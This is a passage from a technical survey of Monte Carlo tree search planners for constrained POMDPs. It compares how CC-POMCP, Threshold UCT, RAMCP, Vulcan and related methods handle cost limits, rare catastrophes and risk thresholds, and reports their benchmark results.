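The planner scores fewer points as the limit tightens, and its cost stays close to the limit down to Δ = 30. At Δ = 20 it loses almost all its points and still exceeds the limit by 27%. Every rollout in this game produces dozens of costs, so the planner has cost data from the first rollout.

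In NIPS's published reviews of *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (2018), one reviewer thought Rocksample was surprisingly easy, because the uncertainty about each rock is separate, and called the Pong test contrived. Another raised the more basic objection that putting a price on cost is equivalent to constraining it only if the planner finds the optimal policy, and that with limited search the chosen actions aren't guaranteed to stay within the limit. Lee and colleagues' convergence theorem applies only as the number of simulations goes to infinity.

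### The same method with a rare catastrophe

In the running example, CC-POMCP should settle at λ = 1,000. Suppose it starts there and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the step size stays at 100,000.

Until a rollout hits the catastrophe, both actions have an estimated cost of zero, and each update lowers λ by 100,000 × 0.0005 = 50. λ therefore falls from 1,000 to zero after 20 rollouts. Keeping it at 1,000 would not have helped, because λ multiplies an estimated cost of zero, so the planner values the risky action at 2 whatever λ is.

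If the catastrophe occurs on the hundredth visit to the risky action, the estimated cost becomes 0.01 and a single update raises λ from 0 to 950. With that estimate, the two actions tie at a price of only 100. At 950, the planner penalizes the risky action by 9.5 units of reward, instead of the 1 unit that the true cost and the correct price would give. It switches to the safe action, and λ falls by 50 per rollout, reaching 100 after 17 rollouts. Soon after λ drops below 100, the risky action leads again and the next update raises λ. The planner's final choice depends on λ when time runs out. For most of the cycle, it always plays the safe action. When λ is close to 100, it randomizes and plays the risky action with probability 0.0005/0.01, or 5%.

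A small step size removes these jumps, but λ then barely changes. With a step of 10, the same sighting raises λ by less than 20 over the next 900 visits. CC-POMCP starts λ at a random value, and with such small steps that value determines which action the search prefers. A search that starts near zero keeps preferring the risky action, while one that starts at 1,500 drops it at the first sighting. Steps that start large and shrink can avoid both problems, but only if enough rollouts remain after the sighting for λ to settle.

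Even if λ settles perfectly, errors in the cost estimate still affect it. It settles where the estimated values tie, so the final choice is the same as under the coin-toss rule of Threshold UCT, which exceeded the limit by 22% on average at 1,000 visits. Rarer catastrophes make the problem worse. At p = 0.0001, λ has to reach 10,000, and the first evidence for this takes about ten times as long to arrive.

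*C-MCTS* (2023) attributes the excessive caution of earlier planners to the high variance of Monte Carlo cost estimates, and replaces those estimates with a cost predictor trained in advance.

### Continuous actions and observations

CC-POMCP works only with small, discrete sets of actions and observations. If an observation is a real number, nearly every rollout returns a new one, so rollouts almost never revisit a node below the first level. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) addresses this with progressive widening, which limits a node with N visits to about kNᵃ children, where k and a are constants and a is below 1. Once a node reaches its limit, further rollouts go back to existing children. The paper combines this rule with CC-POMCP's price updates in three planners, CPOMCP-DPW, CPOMCPOW and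 CPFT-DPW, which differ mainly in how they store beliefs.

Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer's main test, LightDark, puts an agent on a line, unsure of its position, with the goal near 0. The agent can locate itself by moving near a light at 10, but it incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends beyond 12. The limit Δ on expected cost is 0.1. CPFT-DPW earned a reward of 51.9 at a cost of 0.044, and CPOMCPOW earned 17.1 at 0.090. CPOMCP-DPW incurred no cost, but its reward was −6.5. All three also stayed within the limit in a pursuit game that restricts the number of good observations. The researchers then ran an ordinary planner on LightDark with λ fixed at a range of values. CPOMCPOW earned more reward than any of these fixed values, or a mixture of them, achieved at the same cost.

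The price updates needed one further change because rollouts explore bad actions as well as good ones, and the averages higher up the tree include the costs of both. In LightDark, a first move of 1 or 5 toward the light can always be followed by safe moves, so its cost should be zero, but CPOMCPOW estimated 0.18 and 0.32. Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer therefore had each node pass up the lowest cost among its actions. This brought both estimates to 0.00 and raised the share of search spent on the correct move, 5, from 19% to 33%.

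This change is dangerous when catastrophes are rare, because backing up the lowest of several noisy cost estimates passes an underestimate of the risk toward the root. The minimum also ignores what the agent will do. If the next step is the running example, the minimum is 0, although the best constrained policy incurs an expected cost of 0.0005 there.

Progressive widening can make a search miss rare hazards. With k = 1 and a = ½, an action with 1,000 visits has about 32 stored outcomes. If each came from a single simulated transition and later visits only reused them, they would include a catastrophe with p = 0.001 only 3% of the time, compared with 63% for 1,000 fresh draws. CPFT-DPW reduces this risk by moving a set of sampled states through each transition, so 100 states would mean about 3,200 draws. Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer acknowledge that widening can miss costly parts of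 the tree, and they list the use of a single λ for the whole search as another limitation.

### One price for the whole tree

CC-POMCP adjusts λ to the cost at the root and then uses the same λ everywhere, even when the agent has already used most of its allowance or none of it. Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* that a high λ leads the search to cautious plans with little reward and a low λ leads it to plans that break the limit, so it may never explore a good plan in between.

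For example, suppose Δ = 1 and a first move allows three plans: a cautious one with reward 0 and cost 0, a middle one with reward 4 and cost 1, and a reckless one with reward 10 and cost 2. Their priced values are 0, 4 − λ and 10 − 2λ. The reckless plan has the highest value when λ is below 5, the cautious plan does when λ is above 5, and the two tie at 5, so no price makes the middle plan the best.

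However, a coin toss between the cautious and the reckless plan earns 5 at an expected cost of 1, which is better than the middle plan. If the middle plan earned 6, it would be the best choice and would lead at every price between 4 and 6. This follows from the duality argument behind CC-POMCP, which shows that under a limit on expected cost, there is always a single λ at which an optimal plan scores at least as high as every other plan. A single price can still lead a short search to the wrong plan if λ has not settled. The strongest objection to a single price is that some users want every run to stay within the limit, which a limit on expected cost does not guarantee.

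Stocco and colleagues give every history in the tree its own λ. A new node copies the price of its parent. After each rollout through it, the node compares its estimated cost with the allowance left at that point, which is the parent's allowance minus the average cost of the step between them, divided by γ, and moves its own price accordingly. A plus sign marks the modified planners:

| Problem and Δ | Planner | Reward | Average cost | Runs over the limit |
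|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 0.9 | CC-POMCP | −4.83 | 0.66 | 59% |
| Tiger, 0.9 | CC-POMCP+ | −16.17 | 0.30 | 27% |
| LightDark, 0.1 | CPOMCPOW | 30.31 | 0.092 | 10% |
| LightDark, 0.1 | CPOMCPOW+ | 28.00 | 0.017 | 2% |
| Spillpoint, 0 | CPOMCPOW | 3.90 | 0.001 | 80% |
| Spillpoint, 0 | CPOMCPOW+ | 3.93 | 0.001 | 90% |

In Tiger, the agent must open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one of them, and can listen first. The single λ settled at a low value, and the agent opened a door at once. With local prices, λ was higher at the root than deeper in the tree, and the agent listened before opening a door.

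On Tiger and LightDark, the average costs show that the original planners already met the limit on expected cost, which is the only limit the problem states. CC-POMCP+ lost about 11 units of reward on Tiger by being more cautious than the constraint required. The change is still a gain for someone who cares how often a run goes over the limit. On LightDark it sacrificed almost no reward, and the local prices also concentrated the search, putting 63% of its visits on the best first move instead of 49%.

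Spillpoint models the underground storage of carbon dioxide, with a limit of zero on leaks. Stocco and colleagues write that a high global price is enough when no violation is allowed, yet eight of ten runs with such a price leaked, as did nine of ten with local prices. An average cost of 0.001 is close to zero only because the leaks are small. No policy can have a cost below zero, so the margin ζ is zero and the upper bound on λ no longer exists.

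Local prices also need more data because each must converge separately, and Stocco and colleagues warn that this can slow the search. The delay is severe when catastrophes are rare. In the previous section's tree, which has four actions per state, 1,000 rollouts give each action two levels below the root about 16 visits. Those 16 rollouts almost certainly include no catastrophe, in which case the local price can only fall from the value it copied.

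Zhang and colleagues' CVaR-MCTS also keeps a price λ and a remaining allowance at every node, but it limits the CVaR of the cost instead of its mean. Its selection rule gives rarely tried actions the usual bonus, scaled by β_R, but also adds an uncertainty term, scaled by β_C, to their cost before multiplying by λ. The two terms have the same form, so the net bonus is proportional to β_R − λβ_C. Once λ exceeds β_R/β_C, the bonus becomes negative and the search avoids the actions it has tried least. This protects the agent from unfamiliar actions, but it makes an early overestimate of cost even harder to correct.

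Part of the difficulty is that, under a limit on expected cost, the best plan from a later situation depends on the cost the agent would have incurred in situations that never occurred. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces odd behaviour in CC-POMCP and its continuous successors to this dependence and proposes a different problem in which the limit applies again at every later step.

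### Options that carry their own budgets

None of these planners guarantees that expected cost stays under the limit if the search stops early. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) provides such a guarantee with COBeTS, a planner that searches over options instead of single actions. Options are ready-made controllers that run for several steps, such as "move toward the light until the position is known well enough". Each option receives the cost allowance that remains when it starts. If every option keeps its expected cost within that allowance, the whole plan is feasible, however few rollouts the planner has run.

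Options also shrink the tree. With four actions, three possible observations and a horizon of six steps, there are 12⁶ paths, about 3 million. If each option lasts three steps and the branching stays the same, there are 144. COBeTS guides its search with the same price updates as CC-POMCP, but then picks the option with the highest reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. It therefore doesn't randomize its choice, and loses the reward that randomizing would add.

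Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues tested it on LightDark, on Spillpoint and on two problems in which a robot must find its way past a forbidden area:

| Problem | COBeTS reward | CPFT-DPW reward | CPOMCPOW reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 68.6 | 5.9 | −9.2 |
| Spillpoint | 3.40 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| Robot with bump sensor | 5.73 | −4.76 | −3.76 |
| Robot with distance sensor | 5.23 | −4.57 | −4.55 |

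COBeTS met the limit on all four problems. The other planners mostly did too, but in the robot problems they could not search deep enough to reach the goal and wandered. The size of COBeTS's lead is somewhat uncertain because CPOMCPOW's reward on LightDark is −9.2 here, 17.1 in the paper that introduced it and 30.31 in the tests by Stocco and colleagues, so the settings matter as much as the planner.

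A further LightDark experiment varied the number of rollouts from about ten to a thousand, with only feasible options available. COBeTS stayed under the limit throughout, while CPFT-DPW did so only at the higher counts. A planner with few rollouts needs this behaviour, but here it depends on the designer supplying feasible options. In the running example, an option that takes the safe action is feasible under any limit. To certify an option that sometimes takes the risky action, the designer must already know p or have run the thousands of simulations that the planner was meant to avoid.

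## What is gained by tracking the whole trade-off between reward and cost?

A search that weights cost by a single multiplier λ spends its rollouts on the wrong plans whenever λ is wrong. A planner can avoid this by recording each plan's reward and cost, and applying the cost threshold only when it chooses an action.

### Searching for reward and checking the risk afterwards

In *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018), Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues introduced RAMCP (risk-aware POMCP), which maximises the expected payoff while keeping the probability that the payoff falls below a chosen level at or under Δ. They motivate this limit with a gamble that pays 10,000 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected payoff is 100, compared with 99 for a policy that pays 100 with probability 99/100, but the gamble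 pays nothing 99% of the time.

RAMCP makes one decision as follows:

1. It runs ordinary POMCP rollouts, which choose actions by reward alone.
2. When a rollout reaches the required payoff, it copies that history into a second tree and labels each step with its exact probability, computed from the model.
3. It computes an upper bound on the risk of each action, counting every outcome that no successful rollout has covered as a failure. The bound starts at 1 and falls as successful histories accumulate.
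4. It solves a linear program over the second tree to find the action probabilities with the highest expected payoff whose risk is at most Δ, and draws an action.
5. After the real outcome, the new threshold is the failure probability that the program had assigned to that outcome.

In the running example, pessimism combined with exact probabilities can account for the rare catastrophe after a single rollout of the risky action. If that rollout avoids the catastrophe, it covers a probability of 0.999, so the bound drops to the true value of 0.001. Seeing the catastrophe in simulation usually takes about 3,000 visits.

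Chatterjee and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for any number of rollouts. If the bound at the root is u after the first search, the probability that the run ends below the required payoff is at most the larger of u and Δ. However, u can stay close to 1 when many random steps follow. With 20 steps and two equally likely outcomes at each, any fixed plan has about a million equally likely histories. A thousand rollouts cover at most 0.1% of them, so u is at least 0.999.

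If the bound is above Δ but below 1, RAMCP plays the action with the lowest bound and can report that it hasn't met the limit. If no rollout succeeds, its pseudocode picks the action with the highest estimated reward and raises the threshold to 1, which removes the constraint for the rest of the run.

Chatterjee and colleagues ran RAMCP 1,000 times for each risk limit on mazes with up to 67,584 states, allowing 5 seconds for the first decision and 0.1 seconds for each later one. They also compared randomised policies with deterministic ones. In the largest maze, at a risk limit of 0.41, randomised policies earned an average reward of 1,166.8 and deterministic ones 645.0. In a smaller maze, at a limit of 0.3, the averages were 695.8 and 107.5. These limits allow failure in about a third of runs.

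RAMCP's weakness is that its search ignores risk. In the scaled example from the first section, a reward-only search gives the safe action about 36 of 1,000 rollouts. If a safe plan consists of that action followed by three particular moves, each chosen from four, there are 64 possible continuations and most of them get no rollout. The linear program can only choose among plans in the tree, so it may miss the safe plan. The advantage is that the risky action, which the search favors, gets about 964 rollouts, so the planner has a 62% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand hazard there.

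### Adding a learned estimate of risk

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) combines this scheme with the method of AlphaZero, the program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing itself. For each state, the predictor in its planner, RAlph, returns an expected payoff, a failure probability, and a first guess at how often to take each action. The predictor is a table of averages from training episodes. RAlph uses the predictor's payoff and risk estimates at the edge of the search tree, then solves a linear program over the tree as RAMCP does.

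They compared RAlph with their own version of RAMCP over 1,000 episodes per setting. The hallways are small mazes with gold and traps. In the random walk, the agent builds wealth by making safer or riskier bets and fails if it loses everything.

| Problem | Δ | Rollouts per decision | RAMCP: payoff, failure rate | RAlph: payoff, failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway 1 (20 states) | 0.1 | 25 | 30.8, 8.2% | 46.8, 9.4% |
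| Hallway 3 (1,136 states) | 0.1 | 100 | 93.2, 64.9% | 281.7, 0.1% |
| Random walk (50 states) | 0.05 | 50 | 17.8, 23.4% | 23.3, 3.5% |

Even when given more rollouts (500), RAMCP still failed 41% of the time on Hallway 3. On a hallway with 6.5 million states, RAMCP ran out of time, while RAlph earned 1,311 with a failure rate of 6.2% at Δ = 0.1.

RAlph won with less search than RAMCP. On Hallway 3, it created 46 million tree nodes, including those from training, while RAMCP created 145 million. Its advantage comes from keeping what it learns. An ordinary planner keeps at most the part of its tree below the action it took, while a table of risk estimates can collect the 3,000 visits to a rare hazard over many episodes before the agent is deployed. However, these estimates are unreliable for states that training rarely reaches, and RAlph's risk-limited exploration steers away from states that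 look dangerous. Brázdil and colleagues acknowledge that using a predictor gives up the formal guarantee.

### Curves in place of averages

Threshold UCT (T-UCT), the planner of Kurečka and colleagues, uses cost during the search as well as after it. For every history and action in the tree, it stores an estimated Pareto curve of the best achievable pairs of expected cost and expected reward, rather than a single average of each. Because policies may randomise, the curve consists of straight segments, so the planner needs to store only the corners.

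For the running example, the corners are (0, 1) for the safe action and (0.001, 2) for the risky one, with cost written first. Now suppose that an earlier action, "travel", leads to place A or place B with equal probability. At A the agent faces the running example. At B it faces the same choice, but the risky action pays 5. There are four deterministic plans:

| Plan after travelling | Expected cost | Expected reward |
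|---|---|---|
| Safe at both places | 0 | 1 |
| Risky at A only | 0.0005 | 1.5 |
| Risky at B only | 0.0005 | 3 |
| Risky at both places | 0.001 | 3.5 |

To get the curve for an action, the planner takes one corner from the curve of each possible next state, averages these corners weighted by the transition probabilities, and adds the immediate cost and reward. It does this for every combination of corners, then prunes each point that some mixture of other points beats. In this example, pruning removes the plan that takes the risk only at A and leaves the other three plans as corners. To get the curve for a state, the planner merges the curves of its actions and prunes the result in the same way. These steps are Bellman updates, the standard way to compute a state's value from the values of the states after it, applied to curves instead of single numbers. After each rollout, T-UCT repeats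 them along the path to the root.

A finished curve gives the best plan for any threshold, so the planner doesn't have to search for the right weight on cost first. When Δ falls between two corners, the planner chooses randomly between the two actions behind them, with probabilities that make the expected cost equal Δ, as in the coin toss described earlier. If every corner has a cost above Δ, it plays the action with the lowest cost, and if every corner has a cost below Δ, it plays the action with the highest reward.

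T-UCT follows the same rule inside the tree, with an exploration bonus that raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated cost of rarely tried actions. The rule helps T-UCT recover from an unlucky early catastrophe. In the earlier example, an action with p = 0.0001 has an estimated cost of 0.01 after one catastrophe in 100 visits. UCT almost stops trying this action, but T-UCT's coin toss still selects it in 5% of rollouts, and this share rises as the estimate falls. If no further catastrophe occurs, the estimate returns to Δ after about 6,000 more rollouts, even without the bonus. However, that is almost six times the largest average number of simulations that T-UCT ran per decision in the experiments below.

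### Passing the threshold to the next step

After each action, the planner needs a new threshold for the rest of the run. Kurečka and colleagues point out that a gamble that costs C with probability one half adds C/2 to a policy's expected cost, even if the agent wins. Brázdil and colleagues give an example with a risk threshold of Δ = 0.6, in which the agent survives an action that had a one-half chance of destroying it. The threshold for the rest of the run is then 0.2, because ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6. If the planner kept it at 0.6, the total risk could reach 0.8.

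The difficult part is estimating the cost of the outcomes that did not happen. RAlph uses the lowest risk achievable after each of them. In the travel example with Δ = 0.0005, the lowest cost at either place is zero. If the agent arrives at A, RAlph therefore counts zero cost for B and allows 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001 at A. If the agent arrives at B, RAlph counts zero cost for A and allows 0.001 at B. The agent therefore always takes the risk, and its expected cost is twice the limit, even though the tree contains plans that meet the limit.

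| Rule for the new threshold | At A | At B | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost assumed elsewhere (RAlph) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 3.5 |
| Same threshold after every outcome (CC-POMCP) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 2.25 |
| Share of one chosen plan (T-UCT) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 3 |

With ten equally likely outcomes, the rule in the top row can multiply the threshold by ten in a single step. Kurečka and colleagues found the same kind of growth in RAMCP, where the average threshold across outcomes can exceed the current threshold after an update. In their Manhattan task, where costs are easy to underestimate, the threshold often grew until RAMCP effectively ignored the constraint.

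CC-POMCP, which adjusts a single weight λ on cost, stays within the limit in the travel example but wastes part of its allowance at A. Kurečka and colleagues constructed a case where its rule for updating the threshold makes it exceed the limit. The threshold is 0.5, and one action leads with equal probability to a state where the agent can avoid all cost or to a state where it always incurs a cost of 1. A safe policy avoids all cost in the first state, so its expected cost is 0.5. CC-POMCP carries the threshold of 0.5 into both states and incurs an avoidable cost of 0.5 in the first, which raises its expected cost to 0.75. Lee and colleagues describe a rule that would avoid this by taking the new threshold from the branch of the tree that matches the observation. That rule assumes exact cost values, and their pseudocode uses the simpler one.

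T-UCT starts from the allowance Δ_act of the action it has drawn. This is Δ if there was no coin toss, and otherwise the cost of the corner that came up. Let c_t be the predicted cost from the state t that followed. There are three cases:

- Mixing. The allowance lies on the action's curve. The planner finds the best plan with that expected cost, and the new threshold is the cost c_t that this plan assigns to state t. In the travel example, the best plan assigns 0 to A and 0.001 to B.
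- Surplus. The allowance exceeds c_max, the highest cost on the curve. The planner spreads the excess over all outcomes, and the new threshold is c_t + (Δ_act − c_max)(B − c_t)/(c̄ + γB − c_max). Here c̄ is the average immediate cost, γ the discount factor, and B the largest cost any run could incur.
- Infeasible. The allowance is below c_min, the lowest cost on the curve. The planner charges the whole shortfall to the outcome that occurred, and the new threshold is c_t − (c_min − Δ_act)/(γ × the probability of t). This is below anything achievable, so the planner keeps minimising cost.

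Kurečka and colleagues prove that, averaged over outcomes, the immediate cost plus the discounted new threshold never exceeds the old threshold, and that if the old threshold was achievable, so is the new one. Both results hold under the estimated transition probabilities. T-UCT's asymptotic convergence theorem relies on both results.

The surplus rule keeps unused cost allowance for later steps, because cost estimates may be too low and a planner that discarded the surplus would have nothing left when a cost appeared. But even a sound update does not correct a cost estimate of zero for a rare catastrophe. Suppose the risky action has had 1,000 visits without a catastrophe and more decisions follow. Its curve has no cost, so the planner takes it and passes the full allowance of 0.0005 to the next step, although the action has already used 0.001, twice the whole allowance.

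### Three planners on mazes and city streets

Kurečka and colleagues tested T-UCT, CC-POMCP and RAMCP in a shared code base on three tasks:

- Avoid. A robot collects gold in a maze and may slide sideways. Stepping on a trap destroys it with a fixed probability, at a cost of 1. There are 128 small maps of 6 × 6 squares and 64 large ones of 25 × 25 squares with about 10¹⁷ states.
- SoftAvoid. The maps are the same, but each trap charges its average cost every time and the run continues.
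- Manhattan. A vehicle moves among 250 junctions, with travel times drawn from real traffic data, and decides which maintenance requests to accept. A completed job earns 1, and a late one also costs 0.1.

They used 1,144 configurations of the small mazes, 2,304 of the large ones and 600 of Manhattan, varying the map, the threshold and other settings. Each configuration had 300 independent runs. The average number of simulations per decision was:

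| Task and time limit per decision | T-UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small (10 ms) | 324 | 954 | 2,580 |
| SoftAvoid, small (10 ms) | 268 | 874 | 1,920 |
| Avoid, large (50 ms) | 1,017 | 2,634 | 1,378 |
| SoftAvoid, large (50 ms) | 1,041 | 2,587 | 1,458 |
| Manhattan (500 ms) | 387 | 349 | 427 |

T-UCT ran fewer simulations in the mazes because updating a curve takes longer than updating an average. RAMCP's counts are slightly inflated because its linear program is hard to interrupt. On the small Avoid maps, it used about 26 milliseconds per decision instead of 10.

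The researchers measured safety in two ways. By the mean measure, a planner satisfies a configuration if its average cost over the 300 runs is at most Δ. By the weak measure, it does so if a t-test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the true expected cost is above Δ + 0.05. The table gives the share of configurations each planner satisfied, with the mean measure first:

| Task and time limit per decision | T-UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
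|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small (10 ms) | 75%, 86% | 58%, 64% | 65%, 75% |
| SoftAvoid, small (10 ms) | 96%, 100% | 92%, 97% | 68%, 87% |
| Avoid, large (50 ms) | 76%, 94% | 77%, 94% | 40%, 59% |
| SoftAvoid, large (50 ms) | 81%, 100% | 91%, 100% | 52%, 67% |
| Manhattan (500 ms) | 75%, 100% | 94%, 100% | 25%, 45% |

CC-POMCP looks at least as safe as T-UCT on the large problems, but it achieves this by doing little. In Manhattan it refused almost every maintenance request, and T-UCT's payoff was up to ten times higher. Kurečka and colleagues attribute this to CC-POMCP's slow updates of its Lagrange multiplier and to its threshold rule. The simulation budgets were also far smaller than in Lee and colleagues' tests, which went up to a million simulations.

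RAMCP did about as well as the others at a threshold of zero but fell behind as the threshold rose. On configurations where both RAMCP and T-UCT met the limit by the weak measure, their payoffs were close, except on large SoftAvoid maps, where T-UCT earned notably more. That comparison leaves out the many configurations where RAMCP broke the limit.

The mean measure puts T-UCT at a disadvantage. T-UCT aims for an expected cost of exactly Δ, and a planner that achieves this has an average cost over 300 runs that is above Δ about half the time. A perfect planner would therefore satisfy only about half of the configurations in which the limit matters. The figure of about 74% that Kurečka and colleagues quote for Manhattan is compatible with expected costs slightly above Δ, no higher than Δ, or a mix of the two across configurations.

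The weak measure allows for this noise by accepting an excess of up to 0.05, but that is a third of the smallest non-zero threshold, 0.15. How easily a planner passes also depends on how much costs vary. In Manhattan, if late jobs occur independently, a planner that exceeds a threshold of 0.3 by 0.02 passes about nine times in ten. In Avoid, where the cost of a run is 0 or 1, a planner with a true cost of exactly 0.3 passes only about 60% of the time. The 100% in Manhattan therefore indicates that any excess cost from T-UCT was small, but doesn't rule it out.

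More simulations helped T-UCT where costs were random. On the large Avoid maps, where a trap is fatal with probability 0.02, its mean satisfaction rose from 49% at 283 simulations per decision to 69% at 587 and 76% at 1,017. On the same maps in SoftAvoid, where a single visit reveals the cost of a trap, mean satisfaction was already 86% at 278 simulations. Some of that gap comes from noisier averages in Avoid, but a planner that has to discover a 2% hazard by sampling should also have more trouble with few simulations.

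### What 300 runs can show

Three hundred runs are enough to detect large violations. At Δ = 0.15 with costs of 0 or 1, the standard error of the average cost is about 0.02, so a planner with a true cost of 0.25 would almost certainly fail both measures.

The 300 runs provide much less information about failures rarer than 1 in 100. Even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could still be 1% at 95% confidence. A planner that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 74% chance of no failures in 300, and one that fails once in 500 has a 55% chance. When Δ is zero, a planner with no observed failures satisfies the limit under the mean measure. The weak measure is even looser, because the t-test accepts up to nine destroyed robots in 300 runs as compatible with a limit of zero.

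It takes about 30,000 runs, or 30,000 visits inside a search, to distinguish a failure rate of 0.001 from one of 0.0005. That is a hundred times as many runs as each configuration had. The evaluation by Kurečka and colleagues took about 53 hours for the mazes and 75 hours for Manhattan on five machines. Repeating the whole evaluation with a hundred times as many runs would take about 220 days for the mazes and 310 for Manhattan. Testing a few configurations would be feasible, but the maps would also need rarer traps.

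## Can a planner cap the probability or the severity of failure?

Many users care more about the probability that a run fails than about its expected cost. The two are equal when a failure costs 1, ends the run and is the only source of cost, so Ayton and Williams (2018) can write a chance constraint as a constrained MDP in *Vulcan*. The planners below add ways to divide the limit on failure probability among the branches of the tree and to obtain the failure probabilities.

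### One limit at the start or one at every belief

Suppose the failure probability is limited to Δ = 0.0005 and a robot gets a sensor reading after its first move. The reading is clear with probability 0.9 and hazy with probability 0.1. After a clear reading, the next move has no risk. After a hazy one, the robot can take a shortcut that fails with probability 0.005 or a detour that never fails. A plan that takes the shortcut after a hazy reading fails with probability 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, so it meets the limit if the limit is imposed only at the start. But whenever the reading is hazy, the robot takes ten times the permitted risk, which it could compute from its belief at that moment.

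Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, explain that a limit at the root pools the simulated trajectories from all later beliefs, so it treats a plan that spreads its risk evenly the same as one that concentrates it after certain observations. Imposing the limit again at every later belief solves only part of the problem, because each limit still averages over everything beneath its own belief. Zhitnikov and Indelman also know of no answer to how large the limit should be at each depth.

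Applying the limit only at the start keeps failures to one in 2,000 over many missions, which may be enough for the owner of a fleet. An operator who has to justify each move by what the robot knew at the time needs the limit at every belief, and so gives up the extra reward of the shortcut.

Replanning can also make a limit at the root inconsistent with later decisions. If the planner starts each new decision with the full limit of 0.0005, it will reject the shortcut after a hazy reading. The first search's value estimate then includes a reward that the robot will never collect. Threshold UCT avoids this by passing on the allowance that its plan assigned to each outcome, here 0.005 after a hazy reading and zero after a clear one.

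Zhitnikov and Indelman instead limit the risk in each belief. A belief passes if its probability of an unsafe state is at most Δ, and a simulated future passes if all its beliefs do. The plan is acceptable if a required share of the futures pass. The planner can often stop early. With 1,000 futures and a required share of 95%, it can accept the plan after 950 passes or reject it after 51 failures. However, this does not directly limit the risk of the whole run. If each of ten successive beliefs may carry a 1% risk, the run may fail with a probability of almost 10%.

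### A separate test for every path

A limit on total failure probability couples the branches of a tree, because the risk that one branch may take depends on the risk in all the others. Ayton and Williams replace it with a test that the planner can apply to each path separately. If r_i is the probability that step i on a path fails at once, the path's score is

[1 − Π(1 − r_i)] / Π(1 − r_i)

A path's score is the odds of failure along it. A policy's failure probability provably equals its average score over all paths, with a score of zero for paths that end in failure. In the running example, the risky action has one path without a catastrophe. That path has a score of 0.001/0.999 and a probability of 0.999, so the average is 0.001, which is the action's failure probability. If every path scores at most Δ, the average is also at most Δ, and the policy is feasible.

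Their planner, Vulcan, also lets the limit rise with expected reward. A mission designer may accept more risk for a much better mission, but less and less extra risk for each further gain. The user therefore supplies a concave, non-decreasing risk bounding function, which gives the highest acceptable failure probability for each level of reward. For each path, Vulcan compares the score with the limit for that path's reward. It uses the average reward of each action on the path, because otherwise a single unlucky outcome with a low reward could rule out a good action.

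Passing the test guarantees that a plan is feasible, but some feasible plans fail it. In the earlier travel example with Δ = 0.0005, the best plan takes the risk only at place B and earns 3. The path through B has a score of about 0.001, so Vulcan deletes the risky action there and earns 1. A limit that rises with reward can recover the better plan. If the limit is 0.00025 per unit of reward, it is 0.00125 for the risky path through B, which has a reward of 5, and 0.0005 for the risky path through A, which has a reward of 2. Vulcan then takes the risk only at B.

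Vulcan uses UCT to choose actions and keeps every simulated path in memory down to the horizon, because Ayton and Williams designed it for problems where each state takes a lot of computation to evaluate. When a path fails the test, Vulcan deletes its last action. If that leaves a state with no actions, it deletes the action that led there. When time runs out, a cleanup step checks the chosen actions' immediate outcomes that no rollout has reached, and replaces any action that fails.

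Vulcan takes the immediate risk of each action from the model instead of estimating it from rollouts, so it uses the correct risk from the first rollout and can handle rare catastrophes. In the main test, a player chooses among three slot machines that fail with probability 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0015 per play, and a failure ends the game. A planner that estimated risk by sampling would need about 5,990 plays of the safest machine to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

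The stricter test reduced the reward only slightly in these games. With two to eight plays, the best policy that passes it had a reward at most 3.3% lower than the best deterministic policy. With nine plays, a full search took about 18 minutes, while Vulcan came within 0.08% of the same reward on average after 60 seconds. With ten plays and a constant limit of 0.0125, Ayton and Williams compared Vulcan with RAO*, an earlier heuristic search for chance-constrained problems. RAO* found the optimal policy in 3,516 seconds. Vulcan always returned a complete policy when it had at least 310 seconds, with a reward 1.2% below the optimum on average. Ayton and Williams also used Vulcan to plan nine moves for a vehicle that samples an unknown field between obstacles. This problem has about 3.5 × 10¹³ possible histories, and planning took three minutes.

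A complete policy that the planner labels safe satisfies the limit in the true model, provided that the risks supplied to the planner are correct. Policies from shorter searches satisfy the limit only as far as the search explored them. For example, a path that plays the riskiest machine five times has a score of 0.0075, which is below 0.0125, but continuing with that machine to the tenth play raises the score to 0.0151. In the ten-play game, the expected reward that Vulcan reported sometimes fell as the search ran longer, because the earlier estimates relied on policies that turned out to break the limit.

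### A learned estimate and a movable threshold

A planner that doesn't know the risks has to estimate them. Carpin's *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* considers a traveller who collects rewards at different places. Travel costs vary at random, and the probability of exceeding the travel budget must stay within a limit. The method alternates planning with execution, so the planner can respond to the costs so far.

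*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) replaces rollouts with a neural network that takes a summary of the belief and returns an expected reward, a first guess at the best action and a failure probability. To train the network, the planner runs many simulated episodes with the current version and labels each belief by whether a failure followed in that episode. The network then learns to predict these labels, the rewards and the search's choices, and the cycle repeats with the updated network.

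During a search, the planner combines the immediate failure probability p with the future failure probability p′ through the formula

p + δ(1 − p)p′

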